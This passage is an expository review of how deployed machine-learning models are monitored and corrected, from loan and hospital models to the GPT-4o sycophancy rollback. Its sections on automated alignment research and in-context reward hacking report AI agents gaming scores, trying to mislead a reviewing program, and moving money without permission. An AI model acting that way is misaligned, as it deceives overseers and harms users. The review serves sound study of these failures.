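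Oddly, the error-threshold policy's accuracy after a sudden change rose from 49% to 72% when retraining was slow. No policy could start a new retraining while another was in progress, so less of this policy's retraining allowance could be wasted before the change. Schedules did worse because they missed planned retrainings. When retraining and release took 520 steps and a new model was due every 500, half of the planned retrainings never happened. The lender would have the same problem if it planned to retrain monthly but needed five weeks to check each model.

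Dasari's largest effect came from having the model take a small learning step after every case. With these steps, no retraining policy beat never retraining by a meaningful margin in any of 54 comparisons. But each step needs the true outcome immediately after the prediction, and the lender doesn't have it then. Dasari also tested only a linear model and added artificial changes to the loan data, so the drop to 49% doesn't show how quickly a real credit model decays.

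*Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) reports the opposite result, also on synthetic data, finding that retraining in response to errors gave a much better balance of cost and accuracy than retraining on a schedule. The difference may come from Dasari's fixed allowance of retrainings, because an early false alarm uses up one that the system needs later. Retraining in response to errors also depends on a good threshold. In one of Dasari's trials, the same threshold triggered all five retrainings before the change on two random versions of the data and all five after it on a third.

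Frequent retraining sometimes brings little benefit. In retail forecasting, *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) found that retraining less often didn't reduce accuracy, and that retraining monthly instead of weekly cut costs by almost 75% for some types of model. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) found that forecasts often stayed accurate and stable over a wide range of retraining intervals. Where computing is the main constraint, *RCCDA* (2025) offers a policy that provably stays within a resource budget, although its decisions depend on an estimate that can be wrong.

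Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared ways of updating a lending model on 1.35 million loans in chronological order. Between 2010 and 2018, a model that never changed had an average AUC of 0.61, yearly retraining gave 0.66, and a policy triggered by drift gave 0.64 with only one retraining and two recalibrations, which adjust a model's probabilities without changing its ranking of borrowers. Rahman and Tabassum chose the trigger thresholds using the same nine years on which they report the results, which a lender in 2010 couldn't have done, so the policy's favorable trade-off might not hold in practice. Recalibrating every year made the probabilities more accurate on average but less steady from year to year.

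### Choosing among several corrections

Retraining is only one option for a policy engine. *Self-Adaptation for Machine Learning Based Systems* (Casimiro, Romano and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a fraud detector and considers several other options, including replacing the model, asking people for more labels and making the model unlearn bad data. The paper proposes a framework and leaves the experiments to later work.

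Switching between existing models is the easiest option to test because it takes effect at once. Kulkarni, Marda and Vaidhyanathan (2023) built AdaMLS, a prototype that detects objects in images and keeps several models ready. A large model is usually more accurate but slower, so AdaMLS can switch to a smaller one when requests pile up. In preliminary tests, it balanced speed and quality better than any single model. But it measured quality by the models' confidence scores, which can stay high after a data shift even when the outputs are wrong. The *Harmonica* test bed also allows rollback to a stored model.

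Engineers can also let the controller learn which correction to choose. *Applying Machine Learning in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Gheibi, Weyns and Quin, 2021) reviews 109 papers and finds that systems mostly used learning to update their adaptation rules or manage resources. It lists managing the effects of that learning as an open problem.

A recent experiment shows how much the effects of automatic correction depend on the goal. Valli V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, trained a controller to decide after every 200 flights whether to update a model that predicts delays. The controller estimates the reward for updating and for waiting, adds a bonus to the option it has less data on, and picks the higher total. The reward was either the change in accuracy or the change in F1, a score that combines the share of delays caught with the share of delay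 warnings that are right. With the accuracy reward, the controller updated the model about 169 times, and the F1 score was 0.18. With the F1 reward, it updated the model only about 8 times, and the F1 score was 0.23.

About 17.5% of the flights were late, so a model that predicted a delay for every flight would have an F1 score of about 0.30, higher than any policy in the study achieved. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the choice of reward matters than that the controller maintains a useful model.

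### Self-healing machine learning

Rauba and colleagues built a working version of their four-stage framework. In this system, called H-LLM, a language model does most of the reasoning. The stages work as follows:

- Monitoring uses an ordinary drift detector, which starts the process when the data change.
- For the diagnosis, the language model receives summaries of the data before and after the change and suggests possible causes. In one example it pointed out that the lowest insulin reading was negative, which is impossible, and gave a data-entry error a confidence of 10 out of 10.
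- In the adaptation stage it proposes corrections in words, such as deleting corrupted records and retraining. Another part of the program turns these into code.
- Testing tries each correction on recent data and applies the best one only if it beats doing nothing.

Rauba and colleagues measure the certainty of a diagnosis by the entropy of its probabilities, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one cause has all the probability and highest when every cause is equally likely. They prove that the best diagnosis has zero entropy, under a simple assumption about how the system picks its actions. But a system can also be completely certain of the wrong cause, which is why the last stage is so important.

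Write R̂(a) for the error rate on the test data after correction a, and R̂(0) for the error rate with no correction. The rule is to apply the best correction a* only if

R̂(a*) < R̂(0).

Under this rule, a false alarm mostly wastes computing time and test data instead of triggering a harmful change. In H-LLM, more sensitive settings led to higher accuracy after the intervention.

In the main experiment, the team simulated patients with and without diabetes. At a chosen point, they changed the relation between the patients' features and the disease and corrupted 5% of the values in some columns.

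| Method | Accuracy with 2 corrupted columns | Accuracy with 8 corrupted columns |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 44% | 45% |
| New model trained on the new data | 70% | 50% |
| H-LLM | 93% | 68% |

H-LLM did better because it removed records that looked corrupted before retraining. None of the standard methods cleaned the data, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of diagnosing the problem from the benefit of having the option to clean data. A fixed routine that deleted impossible values and then retrained would have been a stronger baseline.

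The faults in the experiment might also be easier for the method to diagnose than the lender's. Rauba and colleagues multiplied values by a constant, and the diagnosis improved as the damage became more obvious. The overtime missing from the lender's data lowers incomes by a few per cent and creates no impossible values, so a summary of the data might not reveal it. In a further test on five public datasets, H-LLM reached 70% accuracy on poker hands, compared with 49% for a newly trained model, but on flight delays it reached only 56%, compared with 54%.

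In the diabetes experiment, a representative sample of the changed data was available for testing before the corrected model went into use. The lender could quickly get such a sample for its document reader, but not for its default-risk model.

Picking the best of many corrections is risky, even with a good sample. Suppose ten new models are exactly as accurate as the current one, but each gets 5% of cases right that the current model gets wrong, and another 5% wrong that it gets right. On a test sample of 400 cases, the best of the ten will typically look about two percentage points better than the current model by luck. A cautious system would therefore require a larger improvement, or test the winner again on cases not used to choose it.

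### When a better component makes the system worse

A correction can pass every test of the component it changes and still harm the system. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, call this a self-defeating improvement. They show that improving one model can worsen the models that use its output, even after engineers retrain those models on the new output. One experiment used a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians with a pair of cameras.

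The underlying cause is entanglement. In the earlier example, the lender had a better risk model with an outdated cut-off and could fix the problem by adjusting the cut-off. But no adjustment helps if the improved component removes information that a later component needs.

Suppose the lender's old document reader overstates every applicant's monthly income by £100. A new reader is exact for the 90% of applicants with salaries, but it records every gig worker's income as the average for all gig workers, which is wrong by £500 on average. The reader's average error has dropped from £100 to £50, so a policy engine that only tests the reader would install it. But the risk model could learn to allow for a constant £100 error, whereas no amount of retraining would let it distinguish a well-paid gig worker from a badly paid one if both have the same recorded income.

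The rule that a correction must beat doing nothing would catch this only if the lender applied it to the final loan decisions and measured the results for gig workers separately. That test needs repayment records, which arrive later than the payslips needed for the misleading test of the reader. A system that accepts whichever evidence arrives first will therefore tend to approve the wrong change.

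### Automated repair of language models

Developers of language models can measure many unwanted behaviours without waiting for outcomes, so automated repair is easier to test. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that starts from a single example of bad behaviour. The agent generates similar requests that might cause the same failure, along with harmless requests that resemble them, then trains the model on a mixture of both kinds and ordinary training data. It adjusts the mixture over many rounds and keeps some categories of request out of training to test whether the repair carries over to them.

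On an outside benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's mistaken opinion, A3 lowered a small Qwen model's failure rate from 68% to 42%, while the model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. When the team trained a Llama model on a random data mixture with the settings that had worked for Qwen, its score on the same knowledge test fell from 46% to 12%. A3 avoided this drop by using 85% ordinary training data, but it then reduced sycophancy by little more than two percentage points.

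In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents more freedom by requiring them to invent training methods to mitigate ten kinds of failure in small open models. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandons a true answer because the user disagrees |
| Jailbreaks | Carries out a harmful request in a disguised form |
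| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes secret or harmful steps for a needless advantage |
| Deception | Under pressure, asserts something it otherwise identifies as false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
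| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it should admit ignorance |

Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a short paper proposing a method, and trained the model for about half an hour on one processor. It could read the other agents' results but not the test questions. A monitoring program rejected methods that copied answers from a stronger model or used benchmark data.

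For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that improves from 40% to 70% has closed half of the gap to 100%. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on three to five benchmarks. Shares of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.47 but a geometric mean of 0.34, and the geometric mean is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. This makes it harder to score well by fitting one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

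For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark whose score no agent had tried to improve. The chosen methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all cases they also worked when tested with Petri, a tool that simulates difficult conversations to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers.

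The comparison with humans was uneven. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety, who submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Participants had up to eight hours but couldn't see any results or revise their ideas. The agents' best method came from about 150 scored attempts, so its score is also partly due to luck. It overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, but a fair comparison would have let the participants run experiments too. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat it as a direct comparison.

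The researchers also tested whether each repair left the model's general abilities intact, using tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following. A method failed if the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's. This criterion can miss a substantial loss when the test is short. With 500 questions and an original score of 60%, the score would have to drop by more than 8 percentage points before the intervals separated.

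In another trial, closer to commercial practice, an agent running on the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 using only about 2,400 training examples. This brought the model's Petri score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. However, the agent had spent 60 hours trying to improve that score, so the result lacks the independent test that the small models had.

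#### Cheating and errors that nobody notices

Of the 1,601 methods in the main study, 39 involved confirmed cheating. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, it imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the program that reviewed proposals. None of the methods the team reported came from cheating. But the count includes only cheating that another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 recognised, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

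The work first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title replaces "Reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures, which fits the evidence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much research on making AI behave as intended involves vague tasks that are hard to check. Automated work on these tasks could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leading developers to trust a system they have failed to fix. Success on ten failures with good benchmarks is little evidence about that danger.

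### Loops that raise a target and its side effects

A language model can also change its behaviour without retraining, by reading the results of its earlier actions. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model does this in pursuit of a goal. In one experiment, the model wrote and revised Twitter posts to attract more engagement. Engagement and toxicity both rose over repeated rounds.

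In output refinement, the model keeps improving the same piece of work, whereas in policy refinement it changes its general approach after an obstacle. For example, an agent that can't pay a bill because the account lacks funds might transfer money from another account without the user's permission. The payment would then go through, and a monitor that counts completed payments would record a successful correction.

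Pan and colleagues conclude that tests on a fixed set of questions miss these effects, because the harm appears only after several rounds of feedback. A developer who tests only the first post, for example, might miss harm in the tenth. The cheating in the study by Chen and colleagues is related evidence from a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. The agents saw their scores after each attempt, and some looked for ways to raise them without improving the method. But the task was very different, so the study doesn't show how often current models make posts more toxic or move money without permission.

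### Success, fresh data and other standards

The experiments differ most in who decided what counted as success, whether the researchers tested the correction on new data, and whether they checked if it harmed anything else.

| Study | Definition of success | Test on fresh data | Other standards checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regol and colleagues | Low error and retraining cost, in a ratio set by the operator | Yes, on later batches | None |
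| Dasari | Accuracy after the change | Yes, on each case before the model learned from it | None |
| Rahman and Tabassum | Steady performance at low cost | Partly, since they chose thresholds on the same years | Ranking and calibration |
| Valli V and Ji | The researchers' reward, based on F1 | Yes, on each batch before an update | Fairness recorded but not used |
| Rauba and colleagues | Accuracy | Yes, mainly on simulated data | None |
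| Zhang and colleagues (A3) | Few failures of a kind that the user identifies | Yes, on new types of request and outside benchmarks | Refusal of harmless requests; general ability |
| Chen and colleagues | Scores on benchmarks that people chose | Yes for small models, no for Claude Opus 4.8 | General ability |
| Pan and colleagues | Engagement or a completed task | The loop itself was the test | Toxicity and other side effects |

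People set the goal in every study, even when software chose the correction. A badly chosen goal had the clearest effect in the flight-delay experiment, where replacing one reasonable measure with another cut the number of updates from 169 to 8.

The language-model studies checked for side effects much more thoroughly than the retraining studies, none of which required a new model to remain fair. Suppose retraining lowers the lender's overall error rate from 8% to 7%, but raises it from 8% to 12% for a minority that makes up a tenth of applicants, while everyone else's falls to about 6.4%. The change would count as a success under the formula at the start of this section if the improvement covered the cost of retraining.

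## Studies of predictive models in use

Most of the published evidence on how predictive models perform after release comes from hospitals, because they keep dated records of each prediction and the patient's outcome. Some studies follow a model in live operation, when staff see its predictions and may act on them. Others are replays, in which researchers run a model on old records in date order, as if a hospital had been using it at the time. Researchers can use a replay to cover ten years of patients and test several corrections on the same data. But the predictions in a replay never affected anyone's treatment, so a replay can't reproduce the feedback loops that make some live models go wrong.

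### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US company that makes software for hospital records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. A later review, *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, reports that the model had an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance, and that it caught 33% of sepsis cases, while 12% of its alerts were correct. At those rates, about 70 patients in 1,000 stays would develop sepsis, and the model would flag roughly 190 patients, about 23 of whom would have sepsis.

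Epic's sepsis model performed much worse than the company had reported, but that doesn't mean the model had deteriorated. One of the researchers says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides had defined the onset of sepsis differently. Epic relied on billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. A standard for a model therefore has to define the outcome being predicted as well as the required score, or two competent monitors can disagree about whether the same model meets it.

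Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites outside evaluations of the model's first version with AUCs ranging from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83.

Epic replaced the model with a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), the first version used the same fixed coefficients everywhere, while the second is trained on local data and predicts a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues evaluated the second version in live use at four US health systems, over 227,091 hospital visits (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The new version triggered the alerts while the old one silently scored the same patients, the reverse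 of the usual arrangement in shadow running. AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and the new version did better at every site.

| Health system | AUC of the new version | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
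| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

An alert threshold of 14 at Michigan catches the same share of cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected. The last column counts patients who had sepsis within an hour, before any blood count was available. Epic advises ignoring scores from that period, so the model gave no reliable warning for these patients, and the AUCs don't reflect them. Staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours.

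The comparison may also overstate the new version's performance. A patient counted as septic only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a culture, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the switch, which is somewhat reassuring. But the overall rate could stay the same while diagnoses shifted towards patients the new version flagged. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions without showing doctors the alerts, but couldn't because the hospitals relied on them.

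The correction has been slow. By August 2025, four years after the 2021 study, Epic counted 95 organisations with 731 hospitals on the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. Outside researchers found the problem, the vendor built a replacement, and each hospital system decided for itself when to switch. Software did not detect the problem or choose the remedy.

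### Calibration drift

AUC measures how well a model ranks high-risk patients above low-risk ones, but it does not measure calibration. In a well-calibrated model, about 10% of the patients given a 10% risk have the event. If all of that model's predicted risks doubled, its AUC would stay the same because the ranking would not change, but doctors who treat everyone above a fixed risk would treat too many people.

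The simplest check compares the average predicted risk with the actual event rate. A fuller one fits the equation

ln(q/(1 − q)) = a + b ln(p/(1 − p)),

where p is the predicted risk and q is the real one. Perfect calibration means a = 0 and b = 1. As *Perioperative risk scores* explains, a slope b below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, for example, patients given a 90% risk really have a 75% risk, and those given 10% really have 25%.

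Sharon Davis and colleagues studied how the calibration of models that predict hospital-acquired kidney injury changes over the years. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) summarises the work. The team trained models on 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on admissions up to 2012. The AUC stayed at about 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated risk. Over the same period, the injury rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, the patient population got older, and more patients had a history of cancer or diabetes.

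*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) compared seven methods and found that random forests and neural networks kept their calibration better than regressions. A companion paper, *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2018), applied the same approach to deaths within 30 days. Ranking again remained stable, while calibration got worse.

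EuroSCORE is a formula that estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports on its predictions for 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start of this period, EuroSCORE predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted that 7.6% would die, and 2.8% did. The formula never changed, so its predictions rose because patients had more of the risk factors it counts. Since a smaller share of them died, the relation between those factors and death must also have changed.

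Such an error can hide bad care. A hospital where 5% of heart patients died in 2011 would have looked much better than its predicted 7.6%, even though the actual average was 2.8%. Multiplying every prediction by 2.8/7.6, or about 0.37, would have corrected the average without a new model, although some groups of patients might still have had the wrong predicted risk. A monitor that tracked only the AUC might never have prompted anyone to make this correction.

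*Validation is not enough* (2026) reports that in several deployed clinical systems, calibration slipped well before the AUC became unacceptable. The decline correlated more strongly with missing inputs and late data than with changes in the patients. These correlations don't prove that faulty data caused the decline, but they suggest that a hospital should check its data feeds before it assumes that its patients have changed.

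### Fairness drift

A model that is fair at release can become unfair later, or the reverse. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, call this fairness drift and looked for it in 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. They trained three random forests on 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then applied them to operations from the next ten years. They left one copy of each model unchanged. For the other, an ADWIN detector monitored calibration across all patients, and after each alarm a statistical test selected the mildest recalibration that would help, or none. This process recalibrated the death model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

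| Gap between groups | Fixed model | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission accuracy, men and women | Widened | Stayed near its original size |
| Death accuracy, men and women | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia accuracy, men and women | Widened | Widened just as much |
| Pneumonia accuracy, Black and White patients | Widened | Both groups did better, but the gap still widened |
| Pneumonia calibration, men and women | Narrowed | Stayed about the same |

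The last row shows how a fairness figure can mislead. The gap between men and women narrowed in the fixed model because its calibration got worse for men and stayed steady for women. Updating corrected the calibration for men, so the gap remained. A policy engine that selected models only by how small the gap was would have chosen the fixed model, although it was worse for men and no better for women.

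Accuracy can also be misleading. At the start, the pneumonia model's accuracy was about 9 percentage points higher for women than for men, but the share of pneumonias it caught was about 18 points lower for women, with an uncertainty range of 1 to 34 points. Pneumonia was rarer among the women, so a model could be right about most of them by predicting that they would not have it.

Across the whole population, the updates restored the readmission model's accuracy and calibration but left it catching a smaller share of readmissions than when it was new. The detector could not prevent this because it monitored only calibration.

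Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory, and they tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests. Women accounted for only 9% of the operations, so the estimates for them were noisy, and an update fitted to everyone mostly reflects the data from men. A separate update for each group would have even less data. The models were also the researchers' own and never guided anyone's care. Still, ten years of data from real patients are good evidence that updating a model for the whole population doesn't reliably fix the gaps between groups.

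### COVID-19 as a test of monitors

The pandemic changed hospitals' patients within weeks in early 2020, making it a real shift with a known date. Davis and colleagues mention a sepsis model in live use whose alerts rose by 43% in the pandemic's first months. The hospital temporarily switched the model off and handed the task back to people. Alerts can be counted the same day without labels, but the count doesn't show how many of the extra alerts were wrong.

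Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, replayed chest X-rays from an archive of 239,235 images taken at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, from 2016 to 2020. Their classifier looked for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. They compared its average AUC with the results of a detector that used no labels. The detector condensed each image into a list of numbers, combined these with the classifier's outputs, and tested whether recent images differed from earlier ones.

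The AUC hardly changed during the first wave, so monitoring performance alone would not have detected the pandemic. The label-free detector raised an alarm when COVID-19 arrived and again as the first wave ended, with some delay. Because the detector repeated its test over a moving window without correcting for the repetition, an alarm on its own would have been weak evidence, but these two coincided with a change that any radiologist could see.

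It is harder to tell whether the shift was harmful. The steady AUC may mean that the classifier handled the shift well, but it could also have missed some harm. None of the 14 findings was COVID-19, so failing to recognise the disease that mattered most did not lower the classifier's score. The labels came from software that read the radiologists' reports, and the same shift could have affected that software. An average over 14 findings can also hide a drop in one of them. In separate trials with artificial changes in the mix of patients, the average scores moved by less than 3%, while scores for single findings moved more but were very noisy.

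Those trials also show how many images a hospital would need. When Kore and colleagues added male patients to the mix, a sample of 500 images never produced a clear alarm. With 4,000 images, the detector responded once the added men made up 40% of the sample. A small hospital might take months to collect that many X-rays. Sensitivity also depended on the new patients' ages. Adding 5% more patients aged 18 to 35 was enough for an alarm, but it took 30% more patients over 65. The researchers couldn't explain this difference. A hospital relying on the detector would be slower to notice a change among its older patients.

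Kore and colleagues argue that a hospital should monitor its inputs even if it has good labels, because the audit sample can go out of date. Suppose a model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, and staff audit 90 men and 10 women every month to match the hospital's patients. They will measure an error rate of about 9.2%. If the proportions of men and women reverse, the true rate will rise to 18.8%, but the audit will still give about 9.2% until staff update the sample, which an alarm about the inputs would give them a reason to do.

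None of this settles what to do when an input monitor raises an alarm and a performance monitor doesn't. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (2026) treats such disagreements as a separate question and notes that, under current health care guidance, hospitals should decide in advance how to respond.

### Choosing a correction in Toronto

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, also tested corrections. They used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to predict who would die in hospital within two weeks. They call their main evaluation prospective, but it was a replay of records from March 2019 to August 2020.

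Their detector also needed no labels. It found shifts when one hospital changed how often it ordered each of two blood tests, and when the researchers moved a model from community hospitals to academic ones. It detected no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of a third blood test. It also missed the pandemic when the team compared the whole period with earlier years, because the long average diluted a short, severe change. When they compared 14 days at a time, it detected a shift in April 2020.

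The right correction depended on the kind of shift. For differences between hospitals, training on all seven sites helped, but the community hospitals did best with a model first trained on community hospitals alone. Adding data from community hospitals made the model steadily worse at academic ones. For changes over time, updating the model after an alarm worked better than updating it at fixed intervals or not at all. Retraining on the latest 60 days of data worked best. Longer training made the model lose what it had learned earlier.

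The size of the benefit is doubtful. The paper reports an AUC gain of 0.44 over the unchanged model during the pandemic. Since an AUC can't exceed 1, the unchanged model's AUC would have had to be 0.56 or lower, close to guessing. The largest loss the paper reports from any other shift, in any group of patients, is 0.26. The team also used the simulated run to tune the alarm threshold, the amount of data and the length of training. A hospital in 2019 would have had to choose these without knowing that a pandemic was coming.

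The direction of the result is more believable, but it conflicts with Dasari's experiments, in which fixed schedules usually beat alarms. This may be because the Toronto replay contained a single large disruption, which suits a detector. Labels also arrived quickly, because the outcome was death within two weeks. An alarm at the lender could come just as quickly, but the latest 60 days of loans would have almost no final outcomes to train on.

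### Do models age?

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, are the source of a striking figure, that 91% of models degrade over time. They took 32 datasets and four common types of model, which makes 128 combinations. For each one they simulated 20,000 deployments. In each simulation they trained the model on a year of data up to a random date t₀, tested it again dT days later, and calculated

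E_rel = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀),

where MSE is the average squared error. A value of 2 means that the squared error has doubled since training. The team reports degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations.

The paper gives no threshold for how large a rise counts as degradation, so the 91% could include many small ones. The combinations are also not independent, because 15 of the 32 datasets record flight delays at US airports and 11 record share prices. The rest cover four hospital departments and the weather in Basel. Share prices are an awkward test of model ageing. If a share doubles from $50 to $100 and the model's typical error stays at 2%, the error in dollars doubles and the squared error quadruples, although the forecast is as good as before. A random forest also can't predict a price higher than any in its training data, so it will fail in a rising market for a reason that has little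 relevance to models used in hospitals or lending.

Vela and colleagues also make the stronger claim that ageing is separate from data drift, because models failed on data with no abrupt changes. Strictly speaking, though, a fixed model's expected error can't change unless the distribution of its data does. The study does show that a mild shift can make one model fail without affecting another much. On the same weather data, a neural network was accurate for about a year and then failed badly, while a simple linear model stayed accurate throughout. A detector that tests only the data would give the same result for both models.

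Some of the ageing also reversed. Errors in predicting flight delays and hospital waiting times rose and fell in a yearly cycle that wasn't visible in the data. A weather model trained on three months of data had a stronger error cycle, with higher peaks, than one trained on a full year. A monitor that raised an alarm at a peak might trigger retraining just before the error would have fallen anyway.

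The closest comparison outside hospitals is lending. Xu's study of mortgages and Rahman and Tabassum's study of consumer loans both tested model updates on records of real past loans, so the updates did not affect who got a loan. Repayment is known only for applicants who received loans, a problem called selective labels. Such replays can therefore show how well an updated model ranks past borrowers, but very little about the applicants it would newly accept.

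### What would have happened without the correction

In a replay, researchers can run the corrected and uncorrected models on the same patients, as Davis and Subasri did, and measure how the predictions differ. They can't observe whether doctors would have acted on the better predictions or whether patients would have benefited. Live studies can't show how the same patients would have fared under the old model. Wong and colleagues could compare the old and new scores for each patient because the old version kept running silently, but only the new version triggered alerts. They say their study wasn't designed to measure effects on deaths.

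A comparison of death rates before and after the switch needs to include hospitals that haven't switched to the new version, because other things change in the meantime. If the death rate among sepsis patients falls from 12% to 10% at hospitals using the new version, and from 12% to 11% at those still using the old one, the estimated benefit is the difference between the two changes, or 1 percentage point.

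With about 200 organisations divided between the two versions, such a comparison looks feasible. It assumes that, without the new version, deaths would have fallen equally in both groups of hospitals. But organisations choose when to upgrade, and early adopters may also have more nurses or better laboratories, which could themselves reduce deaths. If Epic or a hospital group introduced the next version to hospitals in random order, those differences would tend to even out.

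## Incident reports on chatbots and AI agents

Unlike hospitals, chatbot companies have no record of whether most of their chatbots' answers turned out to be right. Much of the public evidence on how chatbots go wrong after release therefore comes from the companies' own accounts of particular incidents.

### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was markedly sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes answers that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

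OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers to prompts with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and several other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If its weight drops to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, and training begins to favour flattery.

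Before release, the model did well on the measures OpenAI relied on, which were fixed sets of test questions and an A/B test with a small number of users. But the A/B test counted ratings, preferences and usage, so it had the same weakness as the new reward. Users who enjoy flattery will favour it in a test just as they did in the training data. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its published guidelines discourage the behaviour.

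Some of OpenAI's expert testers warned that the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because the trial users liked it, and later admitted this was a mistake. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a channel to discuss it. Their article draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

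The article also reports that OpenAI's leaders had already received puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. At the time, the company searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of psychological distress. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died, though the article doesn't attribute these cases to the April update alone.

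OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version, from late March, was also too flattering, but OpenAI didn't want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding. A monitor that used the March version as its reference would have reported a full recovery.

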